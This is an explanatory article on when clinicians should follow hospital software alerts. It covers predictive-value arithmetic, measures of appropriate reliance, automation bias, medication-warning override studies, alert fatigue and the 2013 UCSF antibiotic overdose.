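# When Clinicians Should Follow AI Recommendations: Evidence from Hospital Alert Systems

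## How hospital alerts work and what counts as appropriate deference

Clinical decision support is software that compares a patient's record with medical knowledge and advises the people treating that patient. Academic groups built the first systems in the 1970s. The tools have since moved into electronic health records and the order-entry screens where doctors prescribe drugs, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, a review of software that guides antibiotic use. Much of the advice arrives as alerts, which are messages about a particular patient or order. An alert might warn that two drugs interact, or that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician normally makes the final decision and can follow the alert or override it, either by dismissing it or by acting against its advice.

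Hospitals have long records of many of these alerts and how clinicians responded, but the records do not show which responses were right. Appropriate deference, or appropriate reliance, means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Doctors who follow every alert will treat some patients for illnesses they do not have, but they will lose the benefit of correct alerts if they dismiss them all.

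### From the record to the response

Every alert starts with a trigger, an event that makes the software run. *Beyond the threshold*, a paper on turning treatment guidelines into software, uses a scheme from Wright and colleagues that separates the trigger from the input data (the parts of the record used in the calculation) and from the intervention (what the software then does, such as showing a message).

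A stroke can leave a patient unable to swallow safely, so a nurse should test the patient's swallowing before giving tablets. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* describes an advisory for this situation. When a nurse scans the barcode of a drug that is due, the software displays a message if the record contains any of three indications of a known or suspected stroke, the drug is taken by mouth, and no one has recorded a swallowing test. *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)* reports on an opioid warning with a similar structure. Whenever a prescriber starts an order for an opioid or a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative), the software searches the record for signs that the patient might misuse the drug. If it finds one, it displays an interruptive alert, which means the prescriber must either cancel the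 prescription or override the alert before doing anything else.

Both of these are fixed rules that people wrote in advance from guidelines or expert opinion, so the same record always gives the same answer. Most hospital decision support still uses such rules, according to the antibiotic review. A rule can fail because it is too crude for the patient or because the record is wrong. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* reports recurring complaints about alerts that contradict the patient's actual list of medicines.

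Other alerts come from predictive models, which developers fit to the records of past patients. A model turns blood pressure, laboratory results, age and other data into a number, such as the probability that a patient will develop sepsis in the next few hours. Someone must then choose the threshold above which that number triggers an alert. The threshold determines the model's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) and its specificity (the share of well patients it does not flag). Lowering it flags more ill patients but also more well ones. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) pointed out that for any test with a continuous scale, the physician can move the threshold to suit the purpose.

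Researchers often compare models by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a cutoff. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen well one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read and write free text, including the clinical notes that older rule-based systems could not use. *A roadmap for medical large language models* describes them summarising records and proposing possible diagnoses, and warns that a merely plausible suggestion can sway a clinician's judgment. Unless the developers add a step that grades each answer, the clinician gets a paragraph to weigh, with no score to compare against a threshold.

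### A worked example

If a model with a sensitivity of 60% screens 1,000 hospital patients, 40 of whom have the illness it should detect, it flags 24 of the 40 and misses 16. With a specificity of 85%, it also wrongly flags 15% of the 960 patients without the illness, which is 144. Staff therefore see 168 alerts. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is 24/168, or 14%.

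This PPV seems shockingly low to people who take "85% specificity" to mean "right 85% of the time." It is low because of the base rate, the share of patients who are ill. Well patients outnumber ill ones by 24 to 1 here, so even a modest error rate among the well produces more false alerts than true ones. In a unit where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, the same model would produce 120 true alerts and 120 false ones, a PPV of 50%. Its sensitivity and specificity would be unchanged, and its AUROC would not reveal the difference either. PPV therefore depends on where a model is used as well as on its alert threshold.

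Now give the 168 alerts to two clinicians. One of them reads each chart and judges every alert correctly. She follows 24 alerts and overrides 144, an override rate of 86%. The other has stopped reading and dismisses 86% of alerts at random. He also follows about 24 alerts, but only 3 or 4 of those are true. A monthly report on override rates would show the two as identical. (Hospitals have recorded rates this high for drug warnings.)

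| Advice and response | Name | Clinician who judges every alert correctly | Clinician who overrides 86% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | Appropriate reliance | 24 | 3 or 4 |
| Right advice, rejected | Under-reliance | 0 | 20 or 21 |
| Wrong advice, followed | Over-reliance | 0 | 20 or 21 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | Appropriate reliance | 144 | 123 or 124 |

The table leaves out the 832 patients who triggered no alert, 16 of whom are ill. A clinician who treats the lack of an alert as reassurance will miss some of them, and those misses won't appear in any count of overrides.

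*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the difference between the two clinicians. It defines reliance level as how often a person follows the software when it disagrees with their own judgment. It divides the loss from bad decisions into reliance loss, which comes from following the software too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it the right number of times but on the wrong cases. Suppose that both clinicians would have left all 168 patients alone without the alert, and that the charts hold enough information to tell the cases apart. The random overrider then has exactly the right reliance level, so his whole loss is discrimination loss, and telling him to override less would not fix it.

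### Measuring whether deference was appropriate

Experiments on people and AI advice usually start from the four outcomes in the table. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such experiments and found that about half scored people this way, by comparing the final decision with the advice. Schemmer and colleagues pointed out a weakness in this method in 2023. A doctor who agrees with correct advice may have reached the same answer alone, in which case the advice had no effect. To measure the advice's influence, a researcher has to record what the doctor thought before seeing it.

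Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Each doctor classified 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw AI advice that was wrong for 5 of them, and could then revise the answer. When the doctor was wrong and the advice was right, the doctor switched to the correct answer in 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When the doctor was right and the advice was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 86% (487 of 569). The doctors therefore gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 14% of the time, more often than they gave up a wrong answer for correct advice, so the 86% is not a sign of good discernment. They mostly kept their first answers, and their accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

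Hospital logs only sometimes allow this kind of analysis. A drug warning usually appears after the doctor has entered the order, so the log records the doctor's initial decision. A sepsis alert may reach a doctor who has written nothing down, or one who suspected sepsis an hour ago and has already sent blood to the laboratory. The log may count both doctors as having followed the alert.

A calibrated model is different from calibrated deference. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to be ill. If 4% of the 1,000 patients were ill, a model that gave every patient a 4% risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it couldn't distinguish ill patients from the rest (its AUROC would be 0.5). Deference is calibrated when staff are more willing to follow advice the more it deserves to be followed.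 Staff may ignore a well-calibrated score, and experienced nurses may respond appropriately to a badly calibrated one because they have learned that its "40%" means about 10% on their ward.

Outcomes can mislead when judging whether someone was right to follow an AI's advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two identical loan applications on which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever party, human or software, was more likely to be correct given what was known at the time. The same applies in hospitals, where a patient with a worrying chart may recover untreated. Reviewers can use the outcome to judge the alert, but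 they have to set it aside to judge the clinician fairly.

### When an alert is worth acting on

Looking at expectations also brings in the stakes, which a count of right and wrong answers leaves out. Suppose a clinician has an alert and no means of learning anything more. Let B be the benefit of responding to a patient who is ill, and C the cost of responding to one who is not: side effects, a wasted bed, time taken from somebody else. Over many such alerts, responding gains B in a share of cases equal to the PPV and loses C in the rest. It is worth acting when

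PPV × B > (1 − PPV) × C.

In the worked example there are 144 false alerts and 24 true ones, so following every alert is worthwhile only if the benefit of early treatment (B) is more than six times the burden of a needless response (C). If B is ten times C, acting on all 168 alerts gains 240 units and loses 144, and the clinician should follow every one. If B is only three times C, acting on all of them gains 72 units and loses 144, and a clinician who cannot tell true alerts from false ones should override them all. The correct override rate for the same model on the same ward can therefore be 0% or 100%, depending on the ratio of B to C.

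Pauker and Kassirer developed this rule in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) for doctors deciding whether to treat a disease they were unsure about. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues restate it as a probability, with treatment justified when the chance of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/C). If B is six times C, the threshold is one in seven, the 14% in the example. They also add a weight for the patient's own values. For a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as the standard calculation assumes, B would have to be twelve times C to give the same threshold. Thresholds vary widely in practice. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable because it can kill quickly, with a suspicious spot on the lung, where they want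 to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy.

Usually, though, the clinician can find out more. Pauker and Kassirer's paper has two thresholds, and between them the doctor should run a test and act on the result. For an alert, the test may be a look at the chart or a walk to the bedside. In the unfavourable case above, where the benefit is three times the cost of a needless response, suppose a check costs a tenth as much as that response and is always correct. Checking all 168 patients then costs 16.8 units and secures the full 72 units of benefit, for a net gain of about 55. Responding to every alert without checking loses 72 units, and ignoring every alert gains nothing. Real checks are sometimes wrong, which reduces the gain, but the margin is wide.

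Some alerts are easier to check than others. The nurse with the barcode scanner can see at a glance whether the chart contains a swallowing test, but confirming a sepsis score may take an examination, blood tests and several hours. Fok and Weld argue that explanations of AI advice help people decide well only to the extent that they make the advice easier to check. Most explanations in the experiments they collected listed the factors that most influenced the model's output, and these lists seldom let anyone tell whether the output was correct.

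The time spent checking alerts also adds up. At one minute each, 168 alerts take nearly three hours, most of it spent on patients who are well. Alert fatigue occurs when staff receive too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, and pay less attention to all of them, including the correct ones. For this reason, *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* lists improving the signal-to-noise ratio as its first principle. Fatigue and good judgment can both produce a high override rate, and only a review of individual cases can show which is responsible.

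### Trust, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Designers of AI tools often say they want doctors to trust these tools. Trust is a belief or attitude, in this case the expectation that the software will help, while reliance is doing what the software advises. Lee and See argued in *Trust in automation* that trust guides reliance, particularly when a system is too complex to understand fully. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that people also rely on AI to save time and reduce their workload, and both motives are common on hospital wards.

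In *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, Skitka found that students trusted an automated aid too little, yet often followed it when it was wrong. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, some with an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka warned those students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid was 94% reliable, but the students guessed about 82%. When its instructions contradicted the gauges, they followed the instructions an average of 3.9 times out of 6. They also missed an average of 2.4 of the 6 events that the aid failed to announce, while students flying without an aid missed 0.2.

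Skitka and her collaborators called this automation bias. Its two forms are commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the software did not report it. The students with the aid still made more correct responses overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it, so a tool can be worth having even if it causes automation bias.

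The same pattern appeared when Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave simulated prescribing tasks to 120 medical students near the end of their training. With no alerts, the students missed the dangerous prescription in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut this to 8%. When the software failed to flag the danger and warned about a safe drug instead, the students missed the danger in 78% of scenarios and withheld the safe drug in 64%. Lyell and colleagues had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and provided a drug reference on the ordering screens. Practising doctors might do better than these students did in a simulation.

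Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to calling errors like these "over-reliance." They argue that the label suggests the person was careless and so invites more training, when several different mechanisms can lead someone to miss a problem that the software also missed.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. People avoided the algorithm even after seeing it outperform the human. Hospital alerts seem likely to provoke this reaction. In the worked example, staff see six false alerts for every true one, and each false alert is a visible mistake, even when the stakes justify following every alert.

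A warmer AI tool can make people more likely to follow its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel, 2026), 462 working adults received advice from an AI that either acknowledged their point of view or stayed neutral. The advice always favoured the option the person had not chosen. The warmer version raised the odds of switching by 80% when the person's first choice was wrong and by 51% when it was right.

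## Medication warnings: what high override rates show

Ordering software generates drug warnings by checking each new order against fixed rules in a drug database. An interaction warning means the database lists the new drug as harmful in combination with one already on the patient's medication list. An allergy warning means the drug, one of its ingredients or a close chemical relative matches an allergy in the record. A duplicate warning means the patient already takes the same drug or another from the same family. A dose warning means the order falls outside the usual range, which may depend on the patient's age, weight or kidney function.

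Hospitals often buy their database of drug interactions from a company such as First DataBank and then edit it. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. A committee there maintained about 5,000 interaction rules, which it had taken from commercial databases and revised over the years to reduce false warnings. The rules had three levels. For a life-threatening pair of drugs, the doctor had to stop one of them before continuing. For a pair likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could override the warning but had to pick a reason from a short menu. Less serious pairs produced a notice that did not interrupt the doctor.

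### Why the databases over-warn

A rule about two drugs usually includes their names and little about the patient. One of the 23 override studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) has several examples of this problem, from six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Doctors there overrode 99 warnings that a patient was allergic to acetaminophen (paracetamol). Only 10 came from a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone, and the rest came from allergies to combination products, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone, where the record did not show which ingredient caused the reaction. Doctors who switched a patient from one blood thinner to another were warned about giving both, because the software still counted the first as active. Warnings about the cholesterol drug simvastatin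 often ignored the dose, although the guidelines set a dose threshold.

Duplicate and dose warnings go wrong in similar ways. Poly and colleagues list doctors' reasons for overriding warnings, such as a patient needing two strengths of the same drug or moving from one drug to another. Some dose warnings depended on a body weight that nobody had entered in the record.

A database sold to many hospitals has to cover drug combinations that might matter to any of their patients, so each hospital needs to remove the warnings that don't matter to its own patients. Brigham and Women's lost much of that editing in 2015, when it replaced its home-built record system with a commercial one. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) compared three months under each system. Doctors wrote fewer drug orders under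 the commercial system (36,800, down from 42,097) but overrode more than five times as many warnings (5,535, up from 1,030). The override rate for interaction warnings rose from 73% to 97%.

Part of this increase comes from how Wong and colleagues had to count, because the old system let doctors override only its middle level of interaction warning, while the new one let them override every level. But the new system also produced kidney warnings about potassium and magnesium, mostly for single doses or for orders that followed the hospital's protocol.

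### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of drug interaction warnings and reports a pooled override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the pooled rate is a poor estimate for any particular hospital. The share of overrides that expert reviewers judged inappropriate for the patient varied even more, from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies assessed patient outcomes.

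A 2014 study by Nanji and colleagues compared eight types of medication warning in outpatient prescribing. Over three years, prescribers entered 2,004,069 medication orders and received 157,483 warnings, about one for every 13 orders. They overrode 82,889 of the warnings, or 52.6%. A third of the warnings concerned duplicate drugs, 17% allergies and 16% drug interactions. Reviewers read the patient charts for 600 of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate on average.

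The first two columns of figures below come from Poly and colleagues' table of results by type. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers thought wrong. This calculation assumes the sampled overrides were typical of the rest.

| Type of warning | Override rate | Appropriate overrides | Wrong overrides, as a share of all warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |
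| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Formulary substitution | 85.0% | 57% | 37% |
| Class–class interaction | 69.7% | 69% | 22% |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug–class interaction | 24.4% | 88% | 3% |

Prescribers overrode kidney warnings and allergy warnings at almost the same rate, 78% and 77%. Reviewers judged that prescribers were wrong to override most of the kidney warnings but right to override most of the allergy warnings. By that judgment, at least 69% of the kidney warnings deserved a response, compared with at most 29% of the allergy warnings, because prescribers correctly overrode the other 71%. Override rates alone would give a hospital no reason to treat the two types differently.

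The formulary row is different because a prescriber who wrongly ignores a formulary, which is a list of preferred drugs, may waste money without endangering anyone.

### How much the verdict depends on the reviewers

The 12% figure for interactions is hard to reconcile with Slight and colleagues, who judged 68% of interaction overrides appropriate. Both studies cover 2009 to 2011, share several researchers, and seem to sample the same pool of warnings. Slight and colleagues counted 24,849 interaction warnings, and Nanji and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,900. The override rate was 60.2% in both studies.

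Sampling doesn't obviously explain the gap. Slight and colleagues took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and people who override nearly everything should, if anything, make more inappropriate overrides than average. The criteria probably matter more. Slight and colleagues first judged each drug pair by the severity of the interaction and the quality of the evidence for it, and rated 338 of the 496 overrides (68%) appropriate. They then read the charts to see whether the prescriber had taken the action that would make the combination safe, and found it in 214 of the 338 cases. If an appropriate override requires that action, only 43% of the 496 qualify.

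Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied inpatient overrides at a 793-bed teaching hospital. In their review, Poly and colleagues list 62% of the drug interaction overrides there as appropriate. Across all the studies they reviewed, that figure ranged from 0% to 95%.

Reviewers within a single study nearly always agreed. Poly and colleagues report agreement scores (kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.79 to 0.97. This shows that each study's reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but reviewers in different studies can still disagree about what a good override is. Any estimate of how often doctors wrongly ignore drug warnings therefore depends heavily on the criteria used.

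### The reasons doctors give

Many systems ask doctors for a reason when they override a warning, which seems like an easy way to check whether the override was sensible. The most common answer is some version of "will monitor." *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) studied a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction warnings in 2020. Of the stated reasons, 33% were "will monitor as recommended" and 27% were promises to adjust the dose.

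Slight and colleagues checked whether prescribers did what they promised when they overrode a warning. The researchers set a deadline for each monitoring test, such as three weeks for a clotting test in a patient on warfarin and two weeks for a digoxin level. Prescribers gave the reason "will monitor as recommended" for 121 otherwise appropriate overrides and ordered the test in time for 43 of them (36%). Those who promised to adjust the dose did so, or monitored the patient suitably, in 21 of 35 cases (60%). The claim that a patient had already tolerated the combination was more often supported: in 63 of 78 cases (81%), the patient had taken both drugs for long enough.

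Prescribers gave the reason "other" for another 80 overrides, with no explanation. The charts contained a plausible justification for 70 of these, usually that the patient had taken both drugs before. The charts therefore supported these overrides more often than the ones where prescribers promised to monitor.

The menu of override reasons is partly responsible. A hurried prescriber has to select a reason to get past the screen, and "will monitor" sounds responsible but commits nobody to monitoring the patient unless the software turns it into a test order. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that some reasons passed the problem to another person, although other staff often cannot see what the prescriber chose. Many other reasons were complaints that the warning was inaccurate, which are more useful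 to a hospital because they show which alert rules need fixing.

### Do wrong overrides harm patients?

The intensive care study with the acetaminophen warnings also followed patients after the override. Its reviewers judged 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Poly and colleagues report 16.5 adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high with inappropriate overrides. The people who decided whether an event had occurred did not know whether the reviewers had judged the override appropriate.

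These numbers are less alarming than they look. Among 1,636 overrides in which the patient received the drug, the researchers found 56 events, and they classed 52 of those as only possibly due to the drug. Many were a lengthening of the QT interval, a change on the heart tracing that can come before a dangerous rhythm. One patient developed such a rhythm and died a few days later. That patient's QT interval was already long on admission, and the doctor had added trazodone to two other drugs, one of which was the subject of the warning.

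The case also shows why the sixfold difference does not prove that following the warnings would have prevented the harm. The reviewers considered the patient's initial QT interval when they graded an override. A long interval could lead them to grade the override inappropriate, and it also puts the patient in more danger whatever the doctor does. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017), an earlier study of the same hospital's intensive care units, also found that adverse events were more likely after inappropriate overrides, but it identified only seven events.

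Controlled studies avoid this problem by comparing patients whose doctors get warnings with patients whose doctors don't. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers eight such studies of interaction warnings, seven of them randomized, with 43,413 patients in all. The warnings roughly doubled the odds that clinicians changed their prescribing. The odds of the harm the warnings were meant to prevent fell by 14%, but the confidence interval ran from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. Interaction warnings may help patients, but the studies are too small to show whether they do.

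Reviews that include other kinds of medication support are more favourable. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government evidence review, concludes with moderate confidence that electronic ordering with medication decision support reduces errors, and with low confidence that it prevents adverse drug events. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers warnings about doses, laboratory results and diseases as well as drug interactions, and almost all the studies it reviewed reported better prescribing. Warnings can help even if doctors override most of them, because doctors may act on the few that matter most.

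### Does alert fatigue explain the overrides?

Researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue but seldom define it in a way that can be measured. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one stated how to measure fatigue. That review measured it by the number of alerts, which is supposed to be the cause of fatigue, so the measure can't be used to test whether more alerts lead to more fatigue.

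Nanji and colleagues found that override rates ranged from 24% to 85% across types of warning. Interaction warnings had one of the worst records for wrong overrides but only a middling override rate. Ray and colleagues argue that these results may have a cause other than doctors no longer reading warnings. If doctors had stopped reading them, they should override every type at a similar rate, and the most relevant type would have the most wrong overrides. They suggest that prescribers may have underestimated interactions in particular, or that the warnings were badly designed.

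The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Showing fewer interaction warnings would help a doctor who is worn out by them. A doctor who thinks interactions are rarely serious would keep ignoring the remaining warnings, and the hospital might have removed some correct ones without any benefit. For that doctor, Ray and colleagues would make the severity of the interaction clearer.

Their argument does not rule out fatigue, though. Doctors can usually see a warning's type, so a tired doctor might stop reading warnings about drug interactions and kidney function but still read those about duplicates. Judging by the override rates, doctors also don't seem to have learned which types to trust. If they had, they would have overridden allergy warnings far more often than kidney warnings.

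Bad design can cause overrides even without fatigue. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that asked doctors admitting a patient to check the patient's home medicines. It also fired by mistake when an outpatient doctor opened the record, and even an attentive doctor seeing the first patient of the day would dismiss it then.

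#### What happens when warnings repeat

The best test of fatigue would compare the same people's responses as the burden of alerts changes. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues came fairly close in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), which used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for things like vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for fatigue. One is that clinicians have too much information to sort through (cognitive overload), and the other is that they get used to an alert and stop noticing it (desensitization).

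The results for reminders fit the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each reminder for every additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats (the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year). The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so being busy alone did not explain the effect.

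There was less evidence for desensitization. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from their launch, and only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccine, and more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts inviting them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

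Drug warnings were a much weaker test because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall further. About a third of the warnings were repeats. Clinicians who overrode a drug warning the first time overrode later copies of it 99.9% of the time. Fatigue may explain this, or clinicians may have made a reasonable decision and seen no reason to change it, for example because the patient had taken the two drugs together safely for six months.

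A study of painkiller warnings based on patients' genes has the same ambiguity. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that each additional warning raised the likelihood of an override. One possible explanation it gives is that the warnings also fired on refills, when the patient might already be doing well on the drug. Clinicians were more likely to accept the warning after a long gap between prescriptions, particularly one of more than 409 days. Both this explanation and alert fatigue predict that pattern, since a long gap makes the patient's earlier experience less informative and also gives the doctor a rest from the warning.

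After Brigham and Women's switched record systems, doctors overrode some warnings more often, although the danger stayed roughly constant. Haloperidol and ondansetron can both lengthen the QT interval, and both systems warned about combining them with other drugs that do the same. Wong and colleagues found that the override rate rose from 73% to 96% for the haloperidol warning and from 68% to 93% for the ondansetron warning. They thought fatigue might be responsible, because doctors were seeing many more warnings. However, the new system also held its warnings until the doctor signed the orders, and doctors could then dismiss several at once. Some doctors said that to change one drug at that point, they had to enter all their orders again. Even a fully attentive doctor might override more warnings under those conditions.

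Clinicians can also ignore alerts without feeling fatigued. Newton and colleagues (2026) interviewed hospital clinicians for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, and some reported less fatigue from useless alerts. One said staff did not rely on the alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved." These clinicians might have a very high override rate and would still miss a correct warning.

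Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. None of the studies above does this. Ancker and colleagues measured acceptance but could not judge whether each response was right, because there were more than a million alerts to review. Their results make it likely that large numbers of repeated alerts lower acceptance. It is still unknown how many of the wrong overrides of drug warnings this explains.

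### What an override rate can show about under-reliance

The rate of under-reliance is the share of correct warnings that doctors override. The ordinary override rate also counts incorrect warnings that doctors rightly reject, so it is informative only with an estimate of how many warnings are correct. Suppose 40 of every 100 warnings are correct and doctors override 80. At most 60 of those overrides can be right, so doctors must be overriding at least 20 of the 40 correct warnings, an under-reliance rate of at least 50%.

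Reviewing overrides helps, but it leaves out the warnings that prescribers accepted. In Nanji and colleagues' study, prescribers wrongly overrode 53% of interaction warnings and accepted about 40%. They therefore rejected between 57% of the correct warnings, if every accepted warning was correct, and 100%, if none was. For allergy warnings, the range is 22% to 100%.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes one of the few reviews to include warnings that doctors did not override. The reviewers examined 382 warnings, 200 that doctors had overridden and 182 that they had not, and found only 28 clinically relevant. Even if doctors had overridden none of those 28, they had failed to override 154 irrelevant warnings. If 7% of warnings are relevant, a doctor with perfect judgement will override 93% of them, and doctors at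 a hospital with O'Sullivan and colleagues' average override rate of 80% rely on the warnings too much. The reviewers chose drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so 7% is probably too low for drug warnings in general.

Changes in override rates over time are also hard to interpret. Poly and colleagues' table includes kidney warnings in Brigham and Women's intensive care units under two record systems. Under the old system, doctors overrode 74% of the warnings, and reviewers judged 27% of those overrides appropriate. Under the new one, doctors overrode 97%, and reviewers judged 88% of the overrides appropriate. Inappropriate overrides fell from about 54% of all kidney warnings to 12%, even though the override rate rose. However, about half of the kidney overrides that reviewers examined under the new system concerned potassium and magnesium, which the old system had not warned about.

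## The 2013 antibiotic overdose at a San Francisco hospital

In 2013, staff at a children's hospital run by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of an antibiotic instead of one. The hospital's software had warned a doctor and a pharmacist that the order was an overdose, but both dismissed the warning. A nurse found the dose strange but gave it after a barcode scan confirmed that it matched the order. The scan could not detect that the order itself was wrong.

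Override logs rarely show what people were thinking. This case is better documented because Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved, the boy and his mother. Wachter's *The Digital Doctor* (2015) has eight chapters on the overdose, and he has described it in many talks and interviews.

The boy, whom Wachter calls Pablo Garcia, had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic condition that causes repeated infections and bowel problems. At home he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. He had come to the hospital for a colonoscopy.

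### How one tablet became 38½

Doctors often order children's drugs by weight, in milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg), and let the software calculate the dose. UCSF used Epic's record system. Epic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) explains that the software does this calculation when a clinician signs the order. It can use the patient's recorded weight, an ideal or adjusted weight, or a weight the clinician enters for that order.

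The overdose began after a pharmacist reviewed the original order and correctly asked the resident, a doctor in training, to change the dose to 160 mg, which is one tablet (Salber, 2015, *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*). The resident typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the hospital had set up the software to keep the unit used in the last entry. Because the original order was in mg/kg, the new order was for 160 mg/kg.

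The number of tablets implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kg:

160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg, and 6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets.

To order one tablet in mg/kg, the doctor would have needed to type about 4.2. She typed the tablet's strength instead, so the number of tablets came out about equal to the boy's weight in kilograms. The same mistake would have produced an order of 10 tablets for a 10 kg toddler, which might have looked less absurd.

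The order that led to the overdose had the right number but the wrong unit. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* incorrectly attributes the error to a wrong number typed into a single field. The doctor and the pharmacist both had 160 in mind, and Wachter said that the staff saw the number they expected and missed the unit beside it (Seegert, 2015, *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*).

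### The doctor and the pharmacist

According to Wachter in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, the software alerted the doctor that the order was an overdose, and she clicked out of the alert. She could have found the mistake by checking the unit, the calculated dose or the boy's usual prescription. This was under-reliance because she rejected correct advice.

The accounts suggest several reasons for her decision. Wachter emphasizes that UCSF's doctors received about 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. (He sometimes cites more than two million, but that figure comes from heart and breathing monitors in intensive care.) Seegert adds that the system did not distinguish serious errors from slight inaccuracies, so a 38-fold overdose could look like a routine rounding problem. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ),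 puts much of the blame on colleagues who had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts."

Fewer alerts might not help a new doctor whose colleagues have taught her to ignore them, because she may dismiss the first one she sees. If the doctor in this case was sure she had ordered 160 mg, she may also have read the alert and concluded it was wrong. A message showing "38½ tablets; usual dose 1" would have been harder to dismiss as a mistake.

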